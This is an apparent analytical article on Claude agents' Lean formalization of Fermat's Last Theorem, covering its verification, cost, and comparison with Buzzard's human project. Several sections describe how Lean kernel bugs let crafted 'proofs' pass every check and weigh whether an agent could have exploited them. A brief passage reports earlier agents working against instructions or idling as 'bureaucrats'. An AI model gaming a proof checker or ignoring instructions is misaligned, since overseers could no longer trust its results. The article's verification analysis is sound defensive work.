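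The modularity lifting theorem, like the others, covers only what FLT needs. An agent called it "the minimal R = T theorem" in a message that night. In the minimal case, the representations that R describes cannot ramify more than the mod p representation they lift.

Over the next few minutes, several agents separately queried the platform to confirm the new status. At 10:25 pm a member of the team asked in the group chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. The agent that answered recommended calling it "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", because Prove2Me had compiled each proof on its own, taking the statements of the cards below it as given, and nobody had yet compiled all the proofs together. The agent expected the first result of that check the next morning.

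## How the finished proof was checked

The "Proved" status on Prove2Me was not yet a full check, because the platform had compiled each card separately and some mistakes don't show up in any single card. For example, if the proofs of cards A and B rely on each other, both files compile, but neither theorem has been proved.

The finished proof was too long for anyone to find such mistakes by reading the code, so the team relied on automatic checks. According to Anthropic, the proof has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate, of which some 700,000 came from the earlier attempts.

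### From separate cards to a single build

In the group chat that night, an agent explained what the first check would cover. A program would download every file again and recompile it away from the platform. It would confirm that each proof established exactly the statement on its card and used only Lean's three standard axioms and the cards it declared as dependencies. It would also follow the links between cards to make sure they never formed a circle and every chain ended in a card with a complete proof of its own.

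The team recompiled all 29,511 cards on the morning of 18 August. This step would have caught faults in the platform's records, such as a proof filed under the wrong card or an assumption the platform had not detected. But the team still compiled each card separately, so the check depended on a program to match statements across thousands of files.

Such matching could go wrong if two cards used the same name for slightly different definitions. One agent could then prove a statement about one version while another agent relied on it for the other. On 19 August the team built all the files as a single Lean project, in which each full name has one meaning and Lean loads the actual proofs instead of placeholders. The build also rules out cards that depend on one another in a circle, because Lean doesn't allow files to import one another in a loop. The agent in the chat had expected the single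 build to need about a week of work to remove duplicates, another estimate that turned out much too long.

The team set this build to fail unless the final theorem relied on exactly the three standard axioms, so one `sorry` in the proof of FLT or in any result it uses would have stopped the build.

### Comparator and a second kernel

A clean list of axioms does not show what the theorem states. Lean lets programmers redefine familiar symbols, including those for addition and powers, so a project could end with a line that looks exactly like FLT but means something trivial.

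The single build partly addresses this by deriving Mathlib's own statement of FLT from the agents' version. Anthropic then ran comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user gives comparator a "challenge" file, a "solution" file, the names of the theorems to compare and a list of permitted axioms. Anthropic's challenge file imports only Mathlib, so nothing the agents wrote can change what its statement means. Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly that statement using only the permitted axioms.

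Comparator also replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel to guard against tampering during the build. When Lean compiles a file, it can run the file author's own programs in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), describe malicious programs of this kind as a known danger and mention kernel bugs that only such a program could exploit. A replay checks the finished proofs in a fresh kernel after those programs have stopped running.

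All of these checks used the same kernel, so a bug in it could have undermined them all. Anthropic also ran nanoda, a separate version of the kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. In a February update on tests for Lean checkers, Breitner (2026) counted it among three "serious, complete kernel implementations". A proof that exploits a mistake in one kernel should fail in the other, unless both contain the same mistake or the proof exploits a different one in each. Anthropic made and published two small changes to nanoda for speed, which it reports do not alter the rules for accepting a proof. Nanoda accepted every declaration in the project, including the 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas.

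### Buzzard's own run

Buzzard compiled the code and ran comparator himself before he wrote about the proof on 4 September. "It checks out", he reported on Xena. Anthropic had given him access to a machine with about 500 GB of memory, which he needed because the project takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Using Anthropic's machine makes his run slightly less independent, but the code is public and anyone with similar hardware can repeat the check.

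He knew where a gap might be because in the spring he had found that another company's "whole" formalization of the unit distance paper assumed the hardest theorem it needed. He found no gap in this proof, and in Anthropic's announcement he describes it as a proof "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

Buzzard also examined how the argument works, which comparator can't do, and confirmed that the earlier formalization for regular primes covers the small exponents that the Mazur part leaves out. The result doesn't depend on this check. The statement in the reference file covers every n above 2, so the kernel would have rejected the final step if the agents had forgotten a case such as p = 5.

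He did not review the 13 million lines of code as a referee would. According to the project's own documentation, the code "has not been refereed as mathematics".

### Why restricted definitions cannot weaken the theorem

The agents proved special cases of the famous theorems and sometimes used their own definitions of words such as "modular". A convenient definition in the middle of the proof could not have made the whole proof too easy. This follows from logic alone and does not depend on number theory.

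Much simplified, the proof shows that any counterexample to FLT gives a Frey curve, that every Frey curve is "modular", and that no Frey curve is "modular". Together these facts rule out a counterexample however the code defines "modular". The definition could be the textbook one, a restricted version of it, or something unrelated to modular forms.

A bad definition can only move the difficulty from one part of the proof to another. Suppose an agent had defined property M so loosely that every curve has it. Showing that Frey curves have M would then take one line, but showing that no Frey curve has it would amount to showing that there are no Frey curves, which is as hard as proving FLT. If the definition were so strict that no curve had M, showing that no Frey curve has it would be trivial, but showing that Frey curves do have it would be as hard as FLT.

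The same reasoning applies to every other definition the agents introduced, including the definition of the Frey curve, because none of them appears in the final statement. Claude made this argument more briefly in the assessment Anthropic requested after the run.

This protection covers only FLT. In the project's version of Ribet's theorem, for example, the agents' definitions are part of the claim.

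### The Lean bug from September

Five days after Buzzard's post, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of FLT that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick. Lean has a low-level function that extracts part of a string. For one byte at a very large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

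Normally a proof uses only the logical definition, but Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as true. Trail of Bits used both to prove that an empty string equals one with text in it. That is a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including FLT.

The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the mismatch within five days. The fixes first appeared in a test version of Lean 4.34.0, and the stable release followed on 14 September.

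The bug affected the versions of Lean that Anthropic used for its proof, but it could not have helped the agents. Every use of `native_decide` adds an axiom, and the axiom list for the Trail of Bits proof has a fourth entry, with that name. Anthropic's build would have failed on that axiom, and comparator would have rejected it too. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not at fault.

### Bugs in the kernel

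Other bugs that summer did involve the kernel, so they matter more here. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types, according to the Lean developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

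This bug worked even against comparator. The release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), say that nanoda did not share it, but warn that an attacker could write one proof that exploits both this bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Kumar had demonstrated this with a bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed.

More fixes came during and just after the FLT run. The table lists bugs that could make Lean's own kernel accept a false proof, even in a replay.

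| Fixed in | What the kernel got wrong | Did nanoda have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | skipped a check on certain nested data types | no |
| 4.33.0 (10 August) | failed to recognize some expressions that can stand for the type of propositions | no |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | gave answers that depended on the order of earlier comparisons | no |
| 4.33.1 (21 August) | let a counter overflow and corrupt memory | no |
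| 4.33.1 (21 August) | failed to recognize some propositions, so that a proof could extract data it should not | yes |

Anthropic moved the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 within about two weeks of the run. Rebuilding it on 4.33 ruled out the first two bugs in the table, and nanoda's approval is good evidence against the next two. The last bug is harder to rule out, because the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel. Anthropic gives its version only as 4.33. That could mean 4.33.0, which still had this bug, or 4.33.1, which did not. If it was 4.33.0, and the copy of nanoda was equally out of date, a proof that exploited the bug could have passed every check described above.

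The FLT proof is very unlikely to exploit such a bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three bugs from 21 August need "a deliberately constructed input rather than ordinary source code", so an agent would have had to build the exploit on purpose. This is plausible, since Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found these three bugs with the company's internal models. But an agent that could prove a contradiction could have proved FLT in a few lines and would not have needed 29,511 theorems. An agent could still have used the exploit on a single difficult card, though nothing in Anthropic's published excerpts suggests this.

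A fresh check would settle the matter. It could use Lean 4.33.1 or later, an up-to-date nanoda, or Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, which the Lean developers believe never had this bug. Such a check has become much easier. Breitner's February update listed five checkers on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them. By late November the site had 36 entries, some of them variants of one another, and 15 rejected all 97 of its invalid proofs. Those 15 include nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel from Lean 4.35.0.

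The site's tests do not include Claude's proof, which is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the largest valid proof they contain. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and the fastest entry takes about one minute. At those rates, rechecking the FLT proof should take hours at most on a machine with enough memory.

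## What the human project promised and what Claude delivered

Spektrum summed up the story by comparing Buzzard's five years and £1 million with Claude's eleven days. The comparison is unfair because the tasks were different. Claude's eleven days were for the whole proof, while Buzzard's five years were for reducing FLT to theorems from the 1980s, plus some other work that has no counterpart in Claude's run.

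In a narrow sense, Claude has also done what Buzzard promised, which was to prove formally that if a certain list of theorems is true, then so is FLT. A proved statement follows from any assumption, so Buzzard could now prove this implication in one line of Lean by ignoring the list and citing Claude's theorem. He would still need the definitions used in the list, which are a large part of the work. This shortcut would also defeat the project's purpose, which was to formalize an argument that derives FLT from results known in the 1980s.

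### Route, assumptions and generality

Claude compared the two projects in an assessment that Anthropic requested after the run. It described its own work as a finished proof in machine-written files, and the Imperial project as an unfinished library for people to read, reuse and maintain. It wrote that the two do not differ in correctness, since the same kernel checks both on the same axioms. A model's review of its own work deserves some suspicion, but this one is mostly unflattering, and anyone can check many of its figures by repeating the counts on the public code.

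| | Imperial project | Claude's proof |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Taylor's modern route | 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof |
| Assumptions | theorems from the 1980s, including Mazur's theorem and cyclic base change | only Lean's standard axioms |
| Modularity lifting | a general theorem (planned) | the case FLT needs |
| Review | people review every change | agents reviewed one another's statements |
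| Help for readers | a blueprint, and a planned document for exploring the proof | a walk-through and web pages for browsing the code |
| Status in September 2026 | unfinished | finished |

Each project covers mathematics that the other does not. Claude's proof goes further because it assumes nothing, as Buzzard grants on Xena. It also includes two big theorems, Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet's, that Taylor's route avoids, but it leaves out the newer methods that his route needs. *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the Imperial project's plan, lists refinements of the Taylor–Wiles method by Diamond, Fujiwara, Kisin and others, and says one could call the result "a 21st century proof".

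The choice of route matters because FLT has no applications. In his April talk, Buzzard called the theorem "useless" but said that attempts to prove it had led to a lot of number theory, some of it very useful. The intermediate theorems are therefore worth more than FLT itself to anyone who wants to build on a formal proof, and they are also where Claude's proof is narrowest.

An example from Asher's comparison of the code with the published papers shows how narrow it can be. The agents' definition of what it means for a representation to be modular at level N begins:

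```lean
def ModularRepOfLevel (P : FreyPackage) (N : ℕ) : Prop
```

Here P is a Frey package, which bundles the data of a supposed counterexample to FLT. The definition therefore applies only to elliptic curves built from such data. FLT implies that there are no Frey packages, so any statement that begins "for every Frey package" is now trivially true, including the opposite of Ribet's theorem. A theorem of this kind was useful as a step towards FLT, but it gives no further information once FLT is proved.

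The methods behind such theorems can still be useful. The agents could not assume that Frey curves don't exist, so they had to develop a good deal of real theory to reason about them. Claude's list of what it built includes Hecke algebras (the operators that act on modular forms), modular curves and their Jacobians, finite flat group schemes, and the rings of representations used in modularity lifting. Claude adapted parts of the last item from the Imperial project.

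Even the more general definitions may need extra work. In Claude's code, an elliptic curve over the rationals is modular if its point counts match the coefficients of a modular form. The 1995 exposition instead uses several equivalent geometric conditions, including the existence of a suitable map from a modular curve onto the elliptic curve. Asher did not find a proof in the code connecting the two definitions. A mathematician who needed the map would have to supply that proof before using Claude's result.

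### Reading, reusing and maintaining the code

Ullrich (2026), a Lean developer, counted 60,475 Lean files in Claude's project and 8,312 in Mathlib. The median file has 63 lines in Claude's project and 186 in Mathlib. Ullrich thinks the difference probably comes from Prove2Me, which gives each theorem its own file and separates statements from proofs.

That design let agents work in parallel, but it also led to a lot of copying, because agents could import one another's cards but not the smaller lemmas inside the proof files. The proof files contain about 533,000 of these lemmas, or 18 for each theorem. According to Claude's assessment, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat one from another proof file word for word. About a fifth of the lines in these files are copies, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

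The code is also hard to read. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. Many lemmas have machine-generated names. More than 900 files are longer than Mathlib's 1,500-line limit, which only two of Mathlib's own files exceed.

Other figures concern the project's upkeep. Nearly a third of its bytes are generated text at the top of files, which switches off some of Lean's automatic behaviour so that each proof runs under the same conditions as when an agent wrote it. About 11,700 files change Lean's limit on how much computation a proof may use, with some raising it to 2,000 times the default and others removing it. The version of Mathlib that Claude used for comparison has five lines that change this limit.

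Despite these precautions, many proofs broke when Lean changed. Upgrading from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, required changes to 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs. After the upgrade, a full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard found that the project took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib with only about six times as many lines, so an average line takes over three times as long.

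Whether this fragility matters depends on who does the repairs. A human team facing more than 5,000 broken files might well give up. Anthropic had the upgrade finished within about two weeks of the run, so an organization with enough computing power can manage the repairs, but somebody has to keep paying for them. When Mathlib's contributors change the library, they also fix the parts of it that the change breaks, which is one reason Buzzard wants his definitions there. Prove2Me instead freezes each collection of theorems at one version of Lean and Mathlib. Chen and colleagues explain that these collections are completely isolated from one another, so an old theorem keeps working, but only alongside others from the same version.

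Claude's proof can't enter Mathlib in its present form. It would break most of the library's mechanical rules, and Mathlib requires contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib also has about 3,000 open contributions, more than 600 of them actively waiting for review. The article cites Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, as saying that the library does not currently accept reviews by AI, and that human reviewers are reluctant to take on AI-written code because most of it is poor. Mathlib took nine years to reach 2.3 million lines. At that rate, it would need about 40 years to absorb the 10.5 million lines of Claude's proof that are not boilerplate. Removing the copies would shorten this, but probably not enough to make it practical.

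Buzzard's own verdict was kinder. In a comment for Anthropic's announcement, he said the proof's many layers show that the products of autoformalization are now "robust enough to be built upon". The agents did build thousands of theorems on top of one another, and the result compiles. That is good evidence that agents can build on each other's work within one project, with fixed versions of Lean and Mathlib and a single goal. Other people with other goals will find it harder to build on that work.

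### What the time ratios compare

Ten years is about 330 times as long as eleven days, and the five-year grant is about 166 times as long. However, the ten-year figure has no clear source, and the grant was for a different task.

The second ratio is still useful as a rough lower bound. Buzzard repeatedly doubted that five funded years would be enough for the whole proof. If he was right, a complete human proof would have taken more than 166 times as long as Claude's run. But he was forecasting a proof written to Mathlib's standards, and a human team willing to prove only special cases, copy lemmas and ignore future versions of Lean might have been quicker. Nobody seems to have estimated how long that would take.

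Two similar results suggest that lower standards account for some of the gap. Both projects had to prove that certain spaces of automorphic forms are finite-dimensional. The Imperial proof took most of 2025, largely because the team wanted good definitions in Mathlib. Claude's agents proved their result, for a different space, during the run, and needed only a version that was enough for the next step. They also worked faster, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of lower standards.

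The eleven days also exclude the earlier, failed attempts, whose length Anthropic has not disclosed. The table shows how much the ratios would change if all the attempts together had taken one or three months.

| Human time | Claude: 11 days | Claude: 30 days | Claude: 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 166 to 1 | 61 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 years | 332 to 1 | 122 to 1 | 41 to 1 |

Even the longest of these guesses leaves a large gap. The Next Web treats the switch to Prove2Me as the only change between failure and success, but Anthropic's account does not confirm that the models stayed the same.

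Parallel work accounts for much more of the ratio. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens a second, one agent working without a break would need 694 days to write the six billion tokens that dozens of agents wrote in eleven days. That is as many hours as roughly ten human work-years of 1,700 hours each. The lowest estimate for a human proof, based on the pace of the Kepler project, was 133 work-years, which makes the ratio of labour about 13 to 1. The higher estimates, based on the odd order theorem, would make it anywhere from 25 to more than 100. These numbers are crude, because an hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. But they suggest that a large part of the 166 comes from running many agents day and night. The Imperial project could not do the same, because few people know both the number theory and Lean.

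The run also used work that other people had finished before it began. Tianyi Peng and colleagues had already built Prove2Me and tested it on smaller projects. Claude's project and the Imperial project both build on Mathlib, but only Claude could draw on what the Imperial project had produced in its first two years. The agents adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and from the earlier proof for regular primes. These are less than 0.2% of the files in Claude's project, but the proof relies on the two sources for its opening reduction and some small exponents.

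### What the run cost and what the grant buys

Buzzard ended his comparison of the two projects by wondering whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. Anthropic has not published a cost. The Next Web gives a list price of $50 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, a comparable model. At that price, the agents' six billion output tokens would cost $300,000.

That figure leaves out the tokens that the agents read. Anthropic has not disclosed how many there were, but the number could be very large because an agent rereads its files and earlier work at each step. The agents that formalized Grinberg's textbook read 148 tokens for every one they wrote, at an estimated total cost of $100,000. Claude's agents wrote about 10.7 times as many tokens. If they read in the same proportion, at the same average price per token, the run would have cost about $1.1 million. This estimate could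 easily be off by a factor of two or more, because restarts wasted about half of the textbook agents' reading and those agents used a different model.

Commenters argued about these numbers in a forum thread that jlebar (2026) started on the day of the announcement. One objected that list prices include a profit margin, which Anthropic would not charge itself. Another replied that the tokens are a poor measure anyway, because the model cost billions of dollars to build. Both points are fair. Anthropic spent what it cost to serve the tokens on the extra run, while an outsider repeating it would pay something closer to the list price. The cost of training matters to somebody deciding whether to build such a model, and it is spread over everything else the model does. None of these sums includes the failed attempts or the salaries of the people who built the platform.

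At $1.30 to the pound, the grant is worth $1.3 million. The run therefore probably cost less than the grant, perhaps only a quarter as much, though the two could be close if the run involved heavy reading.

Anthropic's spending on tokens produced a finished proof of one theorem, with a lot of supporting code that nobody has refereed. The grant frees Buzzard from teaching and administration for five years, which he is using to put general definitions into Mathlib, write out the modern proof and organize other contributors. The £1 million grant was never enough to pay for a complete proof by hand, since it comes to about £7,500 a year when spread over 133 work-years. At a more realistic £50,000 a year, the work would cost £6.7 million, or about $8.6 million. AI may therefore have been 8 to 29 times cheaper for a complete proof, a much smaller advantage than it had in calendar time.

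### Buzzard's response and the remaining work

Buzzard titled his post "Anthropic has beaten me to it" and congratulated the company. He wrote that the proof "tells us essentially nothing" about mathematics, because it follows the early literature faithfully and number theorists already believed the theorem.

He might have gone further, because the agents proved only special cases of Mazur's and Ribet's theorems, so their proof doesn't confirm the general versions that other papers cite. It also gives little information about mistakes in the original papers, since an agent could work around a gap without reporting it, and a gap that affects only the general case might never come up. Asher looked into a number of differences between the papers and the code, and none revealed an error in either.

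The evidence about autoformalization excited Buzzard. If AI can formalize thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expects mathematicians will soon formalize new research as they produce it. Refereeing would become less painful, and authors could no longer hide an assumption behind the phrase "known to the experts". He also hopes machines will check the Langlands program's papers and flag incomplete arguments, so that he can learn whether his worries about the program are justified.

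FLT was an unusually favourable case for such hopes. Mathematicians have explained its proof many times over thirty years, and the agents had a 154-page exposition to follow. A recent paper in the Langlands program may have no exposition other than the paper itself. Its main theorem will often be about objects such as Shimura varieties, so a wrong definition could change the theorem's meaning. With FLT, people could leave the definitions to the agents because none of them appears in the final statement. An expert would usually need to check a new paper's definitions, which would take up time that Buzzard hopes to save. The run makes his forecast much more plausible, but it doesn't show how such checking would work for hundreds of papers.

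Buzzard called it naive to think that he has no work left to do on his own project. He is still contributing to Mathlib. He also still has to create the document in which people can explore the modern proof, and he guesses that Anthropic won't, since it has its formalization and used the older route. Claude also did not prove the general modularity lifting theorem, which was to be the project's next large piece of formal work. Buzzard doesn't have to do any of this by hand, and he had begun to try AI on the project's prerequisites a month before Claude's run.

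At first, people mostly explored Claude's code. Anthropic published it with a guide to how strong each named theorem is, and Buzzard found the accompanying web pages easier to browse than the Lean files. On 5 September, the day after the announcement, Ullrich began studying why the project is slow to compile. The same day, a commenter in jlebar's thread linked to a tutorial called "FLT for human", which explains the argument in ordinary language and uses the formal proof as its outline. The commenter thought that agents would have struggled to write such a tutorial without that outline. The tutorial covers the older route, but it resembles the document Buzzard wants to build for the modern one, which suggests that someone other than him or Anthropic could write at least part of that document.

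Prove2Me also kept growing, and by 9 September it had 186 projects in number theory, topology, combinatorics and other fields, according to DAPLab. Buzzard reported no change to the aims of the Imperial project's grant, which has three years left, in his September post. In April he planned to finish the blueprint for the reduction by the end of 2026.

Claude suggested that people could write new Mathlib versions of the objects it had to build, using its files as a worked reference. Members of the Lean community had discussed something similar in February, before anyone had a formal proof of FLT. On their chat forum, Chris Birkbeck, who co-wrote the proof for regular primes, proposed letting AI formalize a large part of mathematics by brute force in a kind of "mathlib beta". People could try out definitions there and move the useful ones into Mathlib. Anne Baanen replied that such a library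 would quickly need a lot of powerful machines just to compile it. Claude's proof of FLT alone takes almost six hours to compile on 96 processor cores.

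## How fast the field advanced, and why the forecasts missed

The ratio of years to days doesn't show how fast AI agents were improving, because the forecast in years was about people. Earlier AI projects are a better baseline, and the most useful is the combinatorics textbook from March 2026, because Gloeckle and colleagues published its length, how long it took and how many tokens it used.

Their agents formalized 500 pages in a week, or about 70 a day (100 if the book has 700 pages, as Buzzard said). Claude's agents formalized the full proof of FLT, which Buzzard estimated at 2,000 to 3,000 pages, in eleven days, or 180 to 270 pages a day. By this measure, AI formalization became two to four times faster in five months. The increase looks much larger in lines of code, from about 19,000 a day in March to 1.2 million a day in August.

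| Project (2026) | Pages per day | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|
| Topology textbook, January | no page count | 9,300 |
| Sphere packing, March | 6 | 29,000 |
| Algebraic combinatorics, March | 70–100 | 19,000 |
| Unit distance counterexample, June | no page count | 57,000 |
| FLT, August | 180–270 | 1.2 million |

### Why pages and lines disagree

The 13 million lines in the FLT proof include boilerplate and code from earlier attempts. Excluding these, the agents wrote about 890,000 lines a day. If a fifth of those lines are copies, as in the proof files generally, about 700,000 a day remain, still nearly 40 times the March rate.

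Most of the remaining gap comes from the number of lines of code each page needed. The textbook took 260 lines per page, and FLT took 4,300 to 6,500 if Buzzard's page count is right. Gloeckle's team chose a book with complete proofs that relied on little outside Mathlib. The literature behind FLT omits more steps and depends on much theory that Mathlib lacked, so the agents also had to formalize mathematics that those pages don't contain.

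The page count is also unreliable. The agents followed a 154-page exposition and reconstructed whatever it cites, rather than translating 2,000 pages. Counting only the exposition, they covered 14 pages a day, a fifth of the textbook agents' rate. Buzzard's larger figure overstates their work, because it describes a full proof and they proved many of the theorems only in special cases. Depending on which pages one counts, the August run was anywhere from five times slower to four times faster than the March run.

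The textbook agents wrote 80 million tokens a day, and Claude's agents wrote about 545 million, nearly seven times as many. The textbook took about 1.1 million tokens per page, and FLT took two to three million. If all pages were equally hard, the agents would seem to have become less efficient between March and August.

The pages were not equally hard, and none of these units measures the difference. Most definitions in the textbook take a line or two of Lean, and the agents got the hardest one wrong twice. Against instructions, they also kept trying to prove theorems that the book only cites, including Kasteleyn's formula for the number of ways to tile a board with dominoes. They began to develop the theory behind that formula "in broad and very incomplete strokes", which Gloeckle's team counted as wasted effort. Five months later, most of the work on FLT was proving cited theorems, and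 the agents finished it.

A project from November allows a cleaner comparison, because its sources were closer in difficulty to the combinatorics textbook. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalized 20 research papers on mathematical optimization, totaling 411 pages. They first built a library of the background theory, partly by having an AI system formalize sections of a standard textbook. The papers then took 270 lines per page, almost exactly the figure for the combinatorics book. But formalizing them used about 5.4 million tokens per page, compared with 167 million for the book, counting everything the agents read and wrote.

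That is a thirtyfold drop in eight months, though the true improvement is smaller. Agents that the system later dropped did about half of the reading for the combinatorics book. The figure for the papers leaves out the background library and the final tidying of the proofs. Bai's team probably counted tokens in the same way but doesn't say so. Even if these corrections removed most of the difference, the number of tokens needed to formalize a page of mathematics with its prerequisites in place would still have fallen several-fold.

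### Better models and better platforms arrived together

The March run used Claude Opus 4.5 and an ordinary system of shared files, while the August run used a much newer model and Prove2Me. Chen and colleagues leave a comparison of the two platforms with the same model to future work.

Judging by Gloeckle's records, the platform mattered a lot. Of about 30,000 agents, nearly 4,700 gave up because other unfinished work blocked them, and another 14,000 finished without submitting a change. The system kept no record of which tasks depended on which, so it sent agents back to tasks that no agent could yet complete. When the team made agents document their obstacles more carefully, some became what the team calls "LLM bureaucrats", which wrote up why they were stuck and did little else. The team recommended using a dependency graph to decide which agents to launch. Prove2Me is built around such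 a graph, so Opus 4.5 would probably have wasted less effort there, though that doesn't mean it could have proved FLT.

Bai and colleagues ran the opposite test on a small scale, keeping their software fixed and swapping the model. On an eight-page paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both stated all 11 items correctly, and DeepSeek used about a third fewer tokens. The choice of model may hardly matter for easy statements, but that conclusion doesn't extend to the proofs in FLT.

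Another difficulty is that each team chose its own target and published when it succeeded. Anthropic disclosed that its first attempts at FLT failed, but other groups may have abandoned projects without saying so. A common set of problems would help. Lean's website has a public leaderboard where outside participants submit solutions to hard formalization problems. A system from the company Axiom Math leads it with 264 solved. But the problems are already stated in Lean, so the leaderboard doesn't measure how well a system writes definitions.

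Prices are also a poor measure of progress. Gloeckle's team put the cost of formalizing the textbook at about $100,000, but it would have been $430,000 without the discount for text that a model has recently read. The team did not log how often the discount applied, so its estimate could be off by a factor of about four. Comparisons with projects that ran on flat-rate subscriptions add further uncertainty.

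### A crude calculation beat the expert forecast

The most accurate forecast from the spring was a calculation that Buzzard raised in order to reject. It assumed that FLT could be formalized at the textbook's speed and price, which gave an estimate of four to six weeks and $400,000 to $600,000. Claude took eleven days and probably cost $300,000 to $1.1 million, so the calculation overestimated the time by a factor of 2.5 to 4 and was about right on cost. Buzzard knew far more about the problem than the calculation took into account, but he could see no path to a full proof by 2029.

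The calculation came close partly by luck. It did not account for the difficulty of the definitions, which is probably one reason FLT took more tokens per page than the textbook. It also did not account for better models, better coordination and the work that the agents would save by proving special cases. The first omission made the estimate too low and the others made it too high, so the errors roughly cancelled. Buzzard was right that the reasoning was poor, but his reasons for caution turned out to matter less than he expected.

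His main reason was the missing definitions. The agents overcame much of this obstacle, for example in the proof of Mazur's theorem. In April, Buzzard had pointed out that this proof needs versions of modular curves that still make sense modulo a prime. One is the curve X₀(p) modulo the same prime p, which breaks into two lines that meet at finitely many points. According to Anthropic's record, an agent had to classify the line bundles on this curve on the morning of 11 August. (A line bundle attaches a one-dimensional space to each point in a way that varies algebraically.) The agent got stuck on its first approach.

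It then remembered a theorem of John Milnor. Take a piece of the figure that consists of two ordinary lines, without their points at infinity, meeting at s points. By Milnor's theorem, a line bundle on this piece amounts to a line bundle on each line, plus a rule at each meeting point that matches the two spaces there. Every line bundle on an ordinary line is trivial, so only the rules are left, and each rule is a single nonzero number λᵢ. If the i-th meeting point is aᵢ on one line and bᵢ on the other, the bundle becomes the set of pairs of polynomials (f, g) with

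f(aᵢ) = λᵢ g(bᵢ) for i = 1, …, s.

An abstract question about geometry had become one about polynomials and a list of numbers, which is much easier to handle in Lean.

The agents avoided the rest of the obstacle because they never had to design a definition that other mathematicians would want to use. Some of the definitions they wrote apply only to Frey curves. Buzzard had also said that it would be hard to get the definitions for FLT into Mathlib. Nobody tried to do that in this run, so the result doesn't contradict his claim.

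His experiment with Hilbert modular forms had also raised the worry that an AI system needed an expert to correct its definitions. In August, other Claude agents corrected Claude's definitions, and the later steps of the proof were a further check on them.

The shortage of Lean code seemed a serious obstacle in 2023, but it did not stop agents that could learn from Lean's error messages. The run also produced something like Buzzard's missing Rosetta stone, a set of about 30,000 theorem cards that each pair a Lean statement with a description in ordinary language. AI agents wrote both the statements and the descriptions, so some pairs may not match, but the shortage is unlikely to hold back later models.

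Copying a model avoids the shortage of people who know both Lean and the number theory, but large groups of agents have trouble coordinating. Anthropic's first attempts at FLT failed because of these problems, and Buzzard didn't include them in the obstacles he listed in April. A forecaster who had known about them would have had another good reason to expect a long project. Yet within five months of the combinatorics run, dozens of agents could work together for eleven days without losing track of the proof.

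Human review was the only obstacle the run avoided almost completely, because Mathlib already contained the statement of the final theorem. Most theorems aren't already stated in Mathlib, so their formalizations can't avoid review this way.

Prove2Me's usual method makes the review easier for people who can't read Lean. An auditing agent sees a formal statement and the definitions behind it, but not the source text. It writes out the code's literal meaning in ordinary mathematics, and a person compares this with the source. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the auditor noted that a statement covered n = 0, although the problem was about n ≥ 3. This is quicker than reading code, but a person still has to make each comparison and know the subject well enough to spot a difference.

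Buzzard had allowed for progress without giving a date. He was right about what AI could not yet do but badly misjudged how long that would last. A much better forecast would have been hard to make, because the AI projects he could point to in April had mostly avoided difficult definitions, so there was no trend to extend. Claude's agents had far better data during the run, and they still estimated weeks or months for work that took them hours or days.

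### Buzzard's two challenges

Claude proved only what it needed about Frey curves, not the full Mazur's theorem that Buzzard had asked for. The full theorem lists the fifteen groups that the rational points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rationals can form. Anyone who wants to prove it still has to handle the remaining orders and the curves that are not semistable.

Even so, the agents did much of the hard work in the challenge. They proved the finiteness theorem for the Eisenstein quotient, a central part of Mazur's 1977 paper, and they worked with modular curves modulo a prime. This shows that AI can handle this kind of geometry, which may be what the challenge was meant to test.

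The other challenge was to define the moduli spaces of PEL abelian varieties, and here the evidence is weaker. Claude's list of what it built includes modular curves but not the general construction. Modular curves are the simplest case, since they parametrize elliptic curves, which are the abelian varieties of dimension one. Ribet's argument also uses curves that parametrize abelian surfaces with an action of a quaternion algebra, and structures of this type appear in the agents' notes. So the agents apparently built the special cases that the proof needs. Buzzard had said that every known proof of FLT needs these moduli spaces, and this is still true of the special cases. The general definition seems to remain open.

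### From Vinogradov's theorem to Navier–Stokes

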